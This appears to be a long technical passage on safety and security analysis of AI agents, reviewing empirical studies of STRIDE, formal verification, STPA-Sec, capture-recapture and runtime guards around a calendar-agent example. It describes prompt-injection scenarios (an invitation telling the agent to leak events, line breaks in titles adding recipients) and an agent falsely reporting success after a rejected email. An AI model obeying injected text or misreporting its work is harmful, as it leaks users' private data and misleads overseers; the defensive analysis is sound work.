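Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured recall properly. Their subjects were 57 master's students, who applied the element version of STRIDE to a system for publishing a digital newspaper. Microsoft's documentation for STRIDE includes a catalogue of typical threats, arranged as trees. Two security experts worked out which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then checked each team's report against them. (In the third year of the study, only one expert checked the reports.)

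In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. In the third year, the students added login and permission controls to the system before they analysed it, and precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. Most of the threats the students reported were therefore correct, but they missed about two thirds of those on the list.

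Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall in the first two years would have been 0.29. Teams that spent longer on the task didn't find more correct threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues believe the students didn't realise how much they had missed.

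Inexperience explains some of this, but perhaps less than one would expect. The students had seven and a half hours of lectures, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modelling.

The true recall may be even lower than 0.36, because the experts could only count threats in the catalogue, and any others did not affect the score. This omission matters more for agents than for a newspaper's website. For example, a team that applied a catalogue from before language models to the calendar agent could score 100% without mentioning prompt injection.

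The analysis seemed to improve the students' security requirements. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams assumed the system would somehow identify its users. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of login attempts. There were only four such teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time with the system.

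### Why precision fell from 0.62 to 0.40

An experiment with 110 students compared two versions of STRIDE and found an average precision of 0.62 for the per-element version and 0.58 for the per-interaction version. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 master's students, who analysed a home monitoring system. Precision was lower, at 0.40 for per-element and 0.43 for per-interaction.

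Several differences between the experiments could explain the drop. The original teams had three to five members and about four hours, while nearly all the replication teams were pairs with about two hours. The replication also judged every team against a single list of threats, whereas the original had a separate list for each distinct diagram. Its marking was strict too, counting a threat without a proper description as incorrect even if the student had chosen the right element and category. The researchers accepted 7 of the 70 threats that one pair submitted. Across all 22 teams, about 35% of the reported threats were correct.

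The order of the two versions also reversed between the experiments, and neither experiment found a significant difference in precision. This doesn't show that the versions are equally good, because Mbaka and Tuma also tested for equivalence and couldn't establish it. They didn't measure recall. The original experiment did, but later papers give conflicting accounts of the result. Mbaka and Tuma report that it found a significant difference between the versions, while an earlier paper with Tuma as first author reports that it found none. The argument for using the interaction version on the calendar agent therefore still depends on how the agent works rather than on any measured advantage.

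A similar reversal happened with two other methods of security analysis. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which a visual method beat a textual one at identifying threats, and a replication in which the two methods identified threats of equivalent quality. Teams should be cautious about choosing a technique based on a single experiment.

In both STRIDE experiments, students found fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four categories. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that students don't understand how an attacker would bring these about. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, students also made the most errors on repudiation, but they overlooked denial of service most often, partly because the catalogue lists so many ways to cause it.

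This pattern is a problem for anyone analysing the calendar agent, because most of its other threats follow from elevation of privilege. Experience may help. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) notes that experts in earlier studies covered the categories more evenly than novices.

### Seven engineers and a vehicle app

Fewer studies have involved professionals. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed seven people with threat analysis experience, one of them a trainee, as they examined a mobile app that updates vehicle software. A team of three used the element version of STRIDE, listing threats and then ranking them. A team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then trace only those through the diagram. Each team had up to six hours.

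| | Threats first (STRIDE) | Risks first (eSTRIDE) | Found by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 | |
| Correct | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Too little information to judge | 15 | 0 | |
| Correct and high-priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The STRIDE team's list was twice as long as the eSTRIDE team's, but more than half of it was too vague to assess. One entry read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat by stating what data an attacker could collect and what it would give access to. A designer can do little with an entry as vague as the STRIDE team's, or with "the agent leaks data" in a scenario review.

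Tuma and colleagues give both teams a precision of 1.00 because they left out the 15 vague entries. If they had counted these as incorrect, as in the students' replication, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 0.44, close to the students' 0.40. Much of the apparent gap between students and professionals could therefore come from how strictly the researchers marked the reports.

The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. This is weak evidence for methods that start from serious harm, such as MATRA, because only one team used each method, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, and some of the researchers had developed eSTRIDE. The STRIDE team also finished about an hour early. Together, the two teams found 19 different correct threats, and each missed at least six that the other found.

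Scandariato and colleagues measured the speed of STRIDE by adding up every team member's hours, while the other studies used the length of the session. The last column converts the results to correct threats per person-hour, including the time spent writing the threats down and assuming teams of four for the original experiment.

| Study | Subjects | Precision | Correct threats per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
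| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Original experiment, by element | Students | 0.62 | About 1.1 |
| Original experiment, by interaction | Students | 0.58 | About 0.8 |
| Replication, by element | Students | 0.40 | About 1.2 |
| Replication, by interaction | Students | 0.43 | About 1.8 |
| Tuma and colleagues, STRIDE | 3 professionals | 0.44 to 1.00 | 1.0 |
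| Tuma and colleagues, eSTRIDE | 4 professionals | 1.00 | About 0.65 |

Someone planning an analysis could start by expecting about one correct threat per person-hour, though the rate may be lower for a large system. In the third year of Scandariato and colleagues' study, when the diagrams were more than three times as big, the rate fell to 0.5, even with write-up time excluded.

### Where errors survive a proof

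Researchers have studied formal verification by looking for errors that remained in software that already had a proof, rather than by giving students a design and counting what they found.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with correctness proofs that software had checked. Each system keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, which is difficult because servers crash and messages get lost. The researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading and testing the code.

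| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to clients, the network and the disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | The proof still passed after the researchers disabled the protection against carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving software crashed, another tool reported that the program was correct |
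| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code and other parts at the edge of the proof were typically only a few hundred lines long. The bugs there came from false assumptions, such as that the network delivers each message exactly once. In Chapar, a duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data. The calendar agent could have a similar problem with email. Suppose the agent moves Bob's meeting to 3 pm and later to 4 pm, and the mail service delivers the first notice last. Bob will turn up at the wrong time, even though this can't happen in a formal model where notices arrive in order.

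Another bug, in Verdi, resembles prompt injection, although no language model was involved. The code failed to separate one request from the next, so a client could put text in an ordinary request that the server then treated as further commands. The calendar agent's harness could have a similar flaw when it fills in the fixed email template. If it doesn't remove line breaks from an event's title, a stranger might be able to write a title that adds another recipient to the message.

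The specification bugs show that a correct proof can leave out a property programmers may rely on. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this protection, and that they knew the specification omitted it. A programmer who relied on the proof for that protection would still have been mistaken.

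This suggests testing any proof by breaking the design on purpose and seeing whether the proof fails. For the calendar agent, the team could remove the step that notifies attendees and run the model checker again. If the checker still reports that every attendee is eventually notified, the property is wrong. This test would have exposed the formula $\mathbf{AF}\,\neg p$, which stays true even without `send_email`. It also catches some faulty tools, such as IronFleet's, in which one bug could cause any program to be accepted, including one that asserted something false.

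Fonseca and colleagues built a test suite for only the specification, the tools and the connecting code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems. With so few systems, this may be a coincidence, but it makes sense to keep the unverified part of an agent's harness small.

The zero in the last row is the most encouraging result. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol mistakes in the verified systems and found none, while the bug reports for four mature but unverified systems included many. Their search was long, but it does not prove that the verified protocols have no bugs. The verified systems were also research prototypes with fewer features than the unverified ones.

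Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects to this comparison, arguing that a fair one would measure which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues' comparison can't answer that question, because they didn't compare the resources needed for the proofs with those needed for more testing. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, also report considerable disagreement about whether building formally verified systems is practical.

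*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a blog post by the testing company Antithesis about the type of protocol that Verdi implements, argues that programmers would make far more mistakes without a formal specification to start from. It also warns that specifications are rarely complete, and that the finished code is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions.

### Six weaknesses in the calendar agent

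None of these studies gave the same system to a safety team and a security team, and none applied all three types of method to one AI agent. Their scores can't be combined to make these comparisons, because they count different things: safety requirements, threats, and bugs in finished code. To compare the methods directly, researchers could plant known weaknesses in the calendar agent's design and give the design to several teams, each using one method for the same number of hours.

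The following table is an illustration of what such a test might find. It is based on how the methods work, not on measurements.

| Weakness | Scenario review | Threat modelling | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure: the email to Bob names the clinic | Yes, if the team considers what an email contains, not just whether to send it | Probably not, if the team keeps only adversaries with a motive | Yes, if someone writes the privacy property |
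| Injected instruction: a stranger's invitation tells the agent to email out the week's events | Only if the team asks how an adversary could cause each scenario | Yes, if the data-flow diagram starts with the stranger | Finds the forbidden email, but not the invitation behind it |
| Missed notification: the mail service rejects Bob's notice | Yes, if the team asks what happens when a command has no effect | Probably not, because nobody gains | Yes, if the formal model lets the mail service fail and the property requires Bob to hear |
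| Careless confirmation: the user approves without reading | Yes, if the team treats the user as a controller | Only if an adversary could take advantage of it | Only if the formal model lets the user approve anything |
| Wrong label: the office mailing list is on the clinic appointment | Yes, if the team asks how the agent's information could be wrong | Only if an adversary could change the label | Not if the formal model assumes that labels are correct |
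| Badly chosen objective: star ratings reward hiding a failure | Finds the false report, but its cause only if the control structure includes training | Finds the behaviour at most, and only if the team lists the agent as an insider | Not by model checking, but an incentive diagram finds it if ratings affect training |

"Yes" means that the method leads the team to the right question, though the team may still fail to answer it. The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study missed about two thirds of the threats on the experts' list, even though their catalogue contained all of them. Formal verification is more dependable once the condition in the table is met, because its search is exhaustive, but people can still make mistakes when they write the property and the model.

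Scenario review and formal verification have an advantage in finding the disclosure and the missed notification because neither method requires anyone to intend the harm. A threat modeller has no reason to keep these two harms on the list unless accidents count as a source of threat.

Threat modelling contributes most in the case of the injected instruction. The model checker will find the email to the stranger even if the formal model contains no invitations. This shows what the harness must block, but not that a stranger can trigger the email by sending an invitation. A team that knows only the checker's result might dismiss the run as something a sensible language model would never do.

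Careless confirmations and wrong labels are harder for formal verification to handle because it usually assumes that users confirm carefully and labels are correct. The analyst can drop these assumptions by building a model in which the user may approve anything and labels may be wrong. The checker will then report a leak almost at once, but this only confirms what the team already knew, that safety depends on the user and the labels.

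The checker is more informative when there is a safeguard to test. The fixed template doesn't prevent a leak to the mailing list, because everyone on the list counts as an attendee of the clinic appointment and would receive its title if the appointment moved. If the harness also required the user's approval before emailing more than ten people, the checker could show whether a leak to a long mailing list always requires two mistakes, a wrong attendee list and a careless approval, or whether some sequence of calls still requires only one. Only observation can show how often users make either mistake.

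The badly chosen objective is the most likely of the six to go unnoticed, because the usual diagrams of an agent don't show its cause. An STPA team could find that the agent reports success after a rejected email, since false feedback to the user is a standard cause to check. But the team would probably blame the language model's judgement and propose a better model. To find the real cause, someone has to extend the control structure upwards to include the developers and their training process, or draw an incentive diagram that includes the ratings. Both require knowing how the developers trained the agent, which a team that bought its language model from a supplier may not be able to find out.

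## Combining the results into a safer design

After using all three methods on the calendar agent, a team has a list of scenarios, a list of threats and some counterexamples. Many of these describe the same weakness in different words. The team still has to turn them into one set of changes, and the order of the work affects how much it has to redo.

### An order of work

A sensible default is:

1. Review scenarios to agree which losses matter and which commands could cause them.
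2. Model threats on the same drawings, adding people who would cause those losses on purpose.
3. Choose the few properties that justify a proof, and check them.
4. Return each counterexample to the scenario list, change the design, and repeat the steps that the change affects.

Scenario review comes first because it can start from a sketch of the design and a threat modeller needs its list of losses to judge impact. Proof comes last because it takes the most work per question and the team has to redo it whenever the relevant part of the design changes. Proof is most worthwhile when a single violation would be serious, an adversary can keep trying, and the harness controls everything the property refers to. The property "Bob never receives details of another event" meets these conditions, unlike "the agent suggests convenient times".

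A checker prints a counterexample only as a sequence of steps, so each one goes back to the scenario list for interpretation. Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues (2023), in *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages*, ask whether the fault lies in the formal model, the property or the system. In the run `list_events`, `update_event`, for example, private details end up in an event description. If this calendar service hides descriptions from attendees, the formal model is wrong. If the user had agreed to share the details, the property is too strict. Otherwise the design has to change, and somebody should write down how the run could happen in practice.

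Other orders are sometimes better. If an agent is already in use and under attack, threat modelling should come first. If the design is mostly rules about what may follow what, it helps to write a small formal model early. Doing so exposed the ambiguity in "directly followed" before anyone had built anything. Farrell and colleagues run threat modelling and verification side by side from one description of the system. They argue that when separate teams take turns, each analysis can force changes that undo the other, and the design may never settle. An analyst working alone can get some of the same benefit by keeping each round short.

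### From a user's values to four kinds of rule

Doshi and colleagues derived their privacy and notification rules for the calendar agent from what the user and the other attendees value. They restated those values as losses to prevent, decided which losses were important enough to address, wrote the two requirements, and turned each into a specification that software can enforce.

To enforce the specifications, Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers.

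| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the call | Private data may not flow into `send_email` |
| Require | Insists on a call | Each attendee gets one email after every `update_event` |
| Allow | Lets the call through without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirm | Asks the user | Whether an email should include private information |

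The tiers can overlap. An email with private text falls under both "block" and "confirm", so the software needs a rule for which tier takes precedence, such as blocking the text unless the user has approved those exact words. The "allow" example covers only whether the email is necessary, so its content still has to pass the "block" rule. Doshi and colleagues also suggest that a team might require confirmation for emails to outsiders but not for internal ones. This would spare the user many questions, but Bob is a colleague, so another rule would have to stop the leak in the story.

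Doshi and colleagues' rules required a run to include certain steps, such as a confirmation by the user, before private data moves on. With these rules in place, their bounded search in Alloy found no leaks. The search demonstrated feasibility on a small formal model and did not test a deployed system. They had not yet built the software that would intercept an agent's calls, and they left measuring its coverage and its effect on users for later. Their procedure has no separate step for adversaries, and the privacy specification names only `send_email`, so a stranger could still use the route through event descriptions.

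### Adding attackers to a hazard analysis

STPA-Sec, the security extension of STPA, adds deliberate causes when the analyst looks for scenarios. For the disclosure to Bob, the analyst would ask how the agent could send the email by mistake and how somebody could get it to do so. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so fixing a flaw may prevent both.

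The method was tried in a wargame about drones that guard the perimeter of a military base, with an AI agent between the drones and their one human operator. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and select mitigations. The attackers, who did not have full knowledge of the system, used a modified version. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders missed one hazard, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

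The attackers devised 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the system, the defenders had not anticipated 11, and 10 at least partly succeeded. In one successful attack, the intruders created ambiguous signals elsewhere, and the drone left its route to investigate them. Another attack, in which intruders dressed as friendly troops, failed because the defenders had planned identification tags.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. However, the defenders in their wargame missed more than half of the attacks, and no team used a different method for comparison. The outcomes also seem to have been judged on paper, since one of them is that practical testing is required. The wargame better supports having a second team attack the finished analysis.

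*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for neglecting security problems that aren't safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality, and for giving too little guidance on information security. A team can avoid the first problem by listing disclosure as a loss, as both wargame teams did. The lack of guidance is harder to fix because a control structure doesn't show what a message contains, so anyone using STPA-Sec on an agent still needs a data-flow diagram.

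### Using threats to choose what to prove

Farrell and colleagues use threats to narrow the list of properties to verify, whereas STPA-Sec widens the search for causes. They studied the messages that self-driving vehicles exchange about their position and speed. They sorted the threats with STRIDE, gave each a quick rating for impact and likelihood, and picked spoofing and denial of service. Rough ratings were enough because they were only used to set priorities. They set tampering and repudiation aside because digital signatures already address them.

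For spoofing, they modelled a convoy of three vehicles and verified that none could hit the one in front. When they added an attacker who can replace messages, the model checker found a crash. The attacker tells the middle vehicle that the leader's speed is 1 when it is 5. The middle vehicle slows down, and the last vehicle, still matching the leader's speed, runs into it.

The researchers gave the vehicles distance sensors and a rule to stop if the vehicle in front is closer than 10 units. When they ran the checker again, the same attacker could no longer cause a crash. This result assumes that the attacker can't also blind or deceive the sensors. It covers only three vehicles, with starting distances and sensor thresholds that the researchers had calibrated.

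The calendar team can follow this sequence by checking a property without an adversary, adding an adversary from the threat list, and then checking the mitigation against that adversary. The approach can't help with threats that aren't on the list, as Bradbury acknowledges in an online summary of *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages*.

Another part of the study shows why someone has to read the properties being proved. The researchers proved that their code for receiving messages follows a rule about when to brake. As printed, the rule has a vehicle brake when the time it needs to stop, with a safety margin, is no longer than the time left before a collision. This seems backwards, because a vehicle most needs to brake when it has too little time to stop. The proof would succeed anyway, because the specification contains the same condition as the code. Luckcuck distinguishes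 between verification (checking whether engineers are building the product right) and validation (checking whether they are building the right product), and a proof does only the first.

### One weakness from loss to assumption

The leak through event descriptions began as a two-step counterexample. Here is its complete trace through the analysis.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | L1: Private information reaches someone whom the person concerned did not choose to tell |
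| Hazard | H1: Private details sit where someone not entitled to them can read them |
| Unsafe control action | The agent updates an event when the new text contains private details of another event |
| Accident | The agent writes "moved because of a clinic visit" into Bob's meeting |
| Threat | A stranger's invitation tells the agent to copy the week's events into its description, which the stranger can read |
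| Property | $\mathbf{AG}\,\neg d$, where $d$ now means that anyone has received private details through an email or an event description |
| Mitigation | Replace `update_event` with a tool that accepts only an event and a new time, and keep the fixed email template |
| Check | The property holds with the new tool and fails again when the team restores the text field |
| Remaining assumptions | Attendee lists are correct, the language model has no other way to use the calendar credential, and the code matches the formal model |
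| Person responsible | Developer of the calendar tool |

The property deliberately ignores what people might infer from the new time itself, so that limitation belongs in the record too.

The team can read the trace in both directions. A reviewer can follow each loss down to its mitigations to check for anything without a safeguard. A developer who wants to restore the text field next year can follow the mitigation back up to learn why the team removed it. If an assumption turns out to be false, the team can search for every trace that lists it.

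### Merging entries and settling conflicts

The accident and the threat in this trace count as one weakness because the same missing safeguard explains both. The team should still keep both stories, since a reviewer who saw only the threat could mistake a filter on invitations for a complete solution. The filter might stop the stranger, but it would do nothing about the clinic note.

Entries with similar wording may need to stay separate. "Bob's assistant sees private details" could mean that the agent emailed too much, or that Bob was entitled to the details but his mailbox forwards everything to the assistant. An email template would fix the first problem but not the second. A useful test for merging two entries is whether one change to the design would remove both problems.

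Mitigations can also conflict with each other. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes an approach by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a security risk framework and compares pairs of safety and security constraints to find conflicts. Twenty mitigations make 190 pairs, which a team can check in an afternoon because the mitigations in most pairs are unrelated. For the calendar agent, holding every email until the user has read it conflicts with telling attendees promptly.

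To compare whole designs, a team can adapt a rule from automated driving. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) gives each hazard a phase, such as inactive, mitigated or active. One vehicle state is further in mitigation than another only if it is at least as good for every hazard and better for at least one. This illustration applies the rule to designs, using invented ratings of how well each one protects against three of the losses.

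| Design | Disclosure (L1) | Late news (L2) | Unresolved conflicts (L4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, sent at once | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Free text, sent after the user approves it | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Template only | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Template at once, other text after approval | Partial | Strong | Partial |

The last design is at least as good as the second on every loss and better on late news, so the team can drop the second. None of the other three beats another outright. Adding up scores would produce a winner only by assuming how much punctuality a given amount of privacy is worth. It is better to let the people who would suffer the losses choose. Such rankings depend on who makes them. In the drone wargame, the defenders ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked sensitive information first.

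### Remove, constrain, ask

When several mitigations would work, the team should prefer removing a capability over constraining it, and constraining it over asking the user. A tool with no text field can't leak text, however the language model behaves. A template or filter can also prevent leaks, but somebody has to get it right and maintain it. Asking the user depends on their attention every time.

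Suppose the agent asks 30 questions a week and the user misreads one in 50. The user then makes a mistake about every 12 days. If the team removes or constrains enough of the agent's actions to leave three questions a week, the user makes a mistake about every four months. The real improvement may be larger, because people read prompts less carefully when they see them often. Doshi and colleagues want the agent to ask only when a decision may lead to an actual loss.

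Luckcuck similarly advises designers to limit the number of autonomous components that are hard to analyse, and to protect the rest of the system from those they keep. In the calendar agent, the language model can propose a time while ordinary software writes and sends the notice.

A capability must be removed from the agent's permissions as well as its list of tools. If the credential still allows the agent's software to edit descriptions, a later update could bring the capability back unnoticed. Removal also makes the agent less useful. The agent should still ask the user about things only they know, such as whether to move the meeting with Bob, but not about the wording of a routine notice.

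### Recording the argument and the objections to it

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes how engineers assured a drone that inspects mines. They identified hazards such as flying too close to a surface, derived safety requirements from them, and tested whether the drone could retrace its path and land after a failure. They also looked for dependent failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards. The calendar agent's attendee lists could cause such a failure, because a wrong list would defeat both the email template and a check based on privacy labels.

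Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation is a standard way to do this, and the engineers in another of the workshop's case studies used it for an underwater vehicle. For the calendar agent, the main claim could be that the agent doesn't reveal details of one event to people attending only another. Part of the case might look like this:

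| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known objection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails contain only the recipient's own event | Model checking, tests of the template | A line break in a title might add a recipient | The harness now removes line breaks |
| No other route carries text to attendees | Comparison of the credential's permissions with the drawings | The supplier may add a sharing feature | Open: the administrator checks after each update |
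| Attendee lists are correct | Inspection of a sample of events | A mailing list hides who receives the notice | Accepted in part: long lists need approval |
| Users read free text before approving it | None yet | People stop reading frequent prompts | Open: measure it in a trial |

The column of objections keeps the document from presenting only the case in the agent's favour. Someone who didn't write the argument should fill it in, and objections should stay in the record after the team has answered them, since an answer can go out of date. A claim with no evidence, like the last one, should also stay visible rather than be replaced by a general statement that the user is in control.

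The record should also list the weaknesses that the team knows about and won't fix before release. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) defines remediation coverage as the share of identified vulnerabilities that an organisation has fixed. If a review finds 16 weaknesses and the team fixes 12, coverage is 75%, and whoever knowingly releases the software with the other four should sign for them. For software without version numbers, the paper places the release boundary at whatever step a person approves, such as the move to production.

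### Estimating what nobody found

Coverage counts only the weaknesses that somebody found. Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of the rest. Suppose one review of the calendar agent finds 12 weaknesses and a separate review finds 10, with 6 in common. The later review found half of the 12 weaknesses on the earlier list. If it also found half of all the weaknesses that exist, its 10 are half of the total:

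$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weaknesses found by each review, and $m$ is the number found by both. The reviews found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different weaknesses, so about four of the estimated 20 remain unfound. If the team fixes 12 of the 16, about eight are still in the design. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* uses this formula for defects in software inspections.

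The estimate depends heavily on how the team merges duplicates. If it decides that one of the six matches is two different weaknesses, $m$ falls to 5, the estimated total rises to 24 and the number unfound from four to seven. If it discovers a seventh match, the number unfound falls to about two. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises the same difficulty with fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs until it crashes), where it isn't obvious when two crashes come from one vulnerability.

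The formula also assumes that finding a weakness in one review doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Methods that tend to find different kinds of weakness break this assumption and inflate the estimate. Suppose an agent has 20 weaknesses, 10 that cause accidents and 10 that only an attacker would use. Scenario review finds 8 of the first kind and 2 of the second, while threat modelling finds 2 of the first and 8 of the second. Each finds 10, but on average only 3.2 weaknesses appear on both lists, so the formula gives $100/3.2 \approx 31$ instead of 20. Applying it separately to each kind gives $8 \times 2 / 1.6 = 10$ for each, which adds up to the correct total of 20.

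Shared blind spots instead make the estimate too low. Suppose 8 of the 20 weaknesses require knowledge that neither team has, and each team finds three quarters of the other 12. Each list then has 9 entries, with 6.75 in common on average, and the formula gives $81/6.75 = 12$, which leaves out the 8 that neither team could find. Separating the entries by kind doesn't help here, because nobody knows which kind is missing.

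In software inspections, capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects tend to be too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) attributes this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. If the same applies to agents, a team with two reviews should treat an estimate of four unfound weaknesses as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

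For example, Tuma and colleagues observed two professional teams that found 12 and 13 correct threats to a vehicle app, including 6 that both teams found. The formula gives an estimate of 26 threats in total, including 7 that neither team found. This estimate could be too high because the teams used different versions of STRIDE, or too low because of blind spots common to threat analysts.

The comparison is cleanest when two teams apply the same method to the same version of the design without seeing each other's lists, and no one fixes anything until both have finished. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) warns that the estimate may have little value when developers change the code quickly, because new vulnerabilities can appear faster than old ones disappear.

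### When to stop, and when to start again

El Emam and Laitenberger explain that an estimate of the total can help decide whether a document needs another inspection. In the example, the reviews found 16 of an estimated 20 weaknesses, or 80%. A team that had set a minimum of 90% beforehand would review the design again. Given how unreliable the estimate is, it should be able to prolong the work but not end it. Before stopping, the team should also be able to answer yes to these questions:

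- Does every serious scenario end in a mitigation or a signed acceptance of the risk?
- Did the latest round produce only scenarios that existing mitigations already cover?
- Do the chosen properties hold together, fail when the team removes a safeguard, and leave the agent able to do its job?
- Does every assumption that could overturn a result have a person who checks it?

Testing can supply a further criterion for ordinary use. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the chance that the next defect a user encounters will be one nobody has seen before. The estimate is the number of defects seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters with defects so far. If testers of the calendar agent had recorded 200 encounters and three defects had appeared only once, the estimate would be 1.5%. In simulations with 25 encounters, the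 estimate averaged 0.293 and the true value 0.277, so the estimate was slightly cautious. The paper recommends testing until an upper bound, not just the estimate, is below the tolerated risk. This method doesn't work for adversaries, because they look for rare defects instead of meeting them by chance.

After release, the traces show how much of the analysis a change affects.

| What changed | What to repeat |
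|---|---|
| A new tool or a wider permission | The drawings, the scenarios and threats for every flow it touches, and any proof that relied on the old list of tools |
| A new source of text in the context | Threats from whoever can write that text, and the privacy labels |
| A new language model | Tests of its judgement, but not proofs that already let it request any call |
| A false assumption | Every trace that lists it |
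| An incident or near miss | The scenario list, plus a search for the same gap elsewhere in the design |
| A newly published attack | The branches of the attack tree that it affects |

Farrell and colleagues gave their procedure no end point because a system's surroundings keep changing and attackers keep inventing new methods. The calendar team should therefore also set a date for the next review, even if it plans no changes of its own, because the supplier of the calendar service can change what a tool does without notice.

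## Enforcing the findings and checking the assumptions while the agent runs

Between scheduled reviews, the team needs a guard that enforces the chosen properties on every call, and a way to notice when an assumption stops being true. A scheduled review won't stop the calendar agent from telling Bob about the clinic next Tuesday, and it won't reveal that the calendar service added a sharing feature last week.

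### From a property to a guard

A model checker explores every run of the formal model before release. A guard follows the one run that is actually happening:

1. The harness passes each proposed call to the guard before executing it.
2. The guard adds the call to its record of the run so far and evaluates every rule on the result.
3. If the call breaks no rule, the harness executes it, and the guard records what came back. Otherwise the guard blocks the call and tells the language model why, or escalates the decision to the user.

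Suppose the calendar agent has two rules: an email may contain only details of the recipient's own event, and the agent may not move anything else until everyone has heard about the last change.

| Proposed call | Still waiting to hear | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Nobody | Allow |
| `update_event`, moving Bob and Dana's meeting to 3 pm | Nobody | Allow |
| `send_email` to Bob, mentioning the clinic | Bob and Dana | Block |
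| `send_email` to Bob, new time only | Bob and Dana | Allow |
| `update_event`, moving another meeting | Dana | Block |

The last call is harmless in itself, and the guard blocks it only because of what came before. A guard that judged each call separately would allow it. Instead of rereading the whole record each time, the guard can keep the same few facts as the formal model, such as who is still waiting. It should update them only after the mail service accepts a message, or a rejected notice will count as delivered.

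In escalation, software detects a violation and the user decides what to do about it. This differs from asking the user to judge every action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and only three rely on the user to decide whether an action complies. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents, most of which asked for approval often. Two of the proposed systems store the user's answer and apply it to later requests. This reduces the number of prompts but turns a hasty "yes" into a standing rule, so such answers should expire.

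None of the 21 systems came with a proof that its enforcement was correct, so the guard needs testing too. A simple check is to send it a forbidden call every day and confirm that it blocks the call.

### Duties that a guard cannot enforce by blocking

Blocking works when a particular call completes the violation and the guard can detect that call from the record. An email that names the clinic meets both conditions. The duty to tell Bob about a change is a liveness property. The guard can never flag it as broken, because the agent's next call could still be the email that tells him.

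A ten-minute deadline lets the guard detect that the agent has failed to notify Bob, but the guard can't stop the deadline from passing. The harness has to send the template itself before the deadline or warn the user.

The guard can also check duties when the agent reports that it has finished, and refuse to close the task while anyone is still waiting. This catches an agent that forgets Dana, but not one that crashes or runs out of budget, because the check never runs in those cases. The harness therefore has to keep the list of waiting attendees somewhere that survives a crash.

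Some properties can't be checked from a single run. For example, whether the agent's choice of 3 pm reveals something about the clinic appointment depends on which time it would have chosen without that appointment, and the guard's record covers only the run that happened.

### Safe success and the verifier tax

A guard can block every unsafe call and still leave the user with nothing done. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measure both outcomes with the safe success rate, which counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule along the way. Over $n$ tasks,

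$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if it broke at least one rule.

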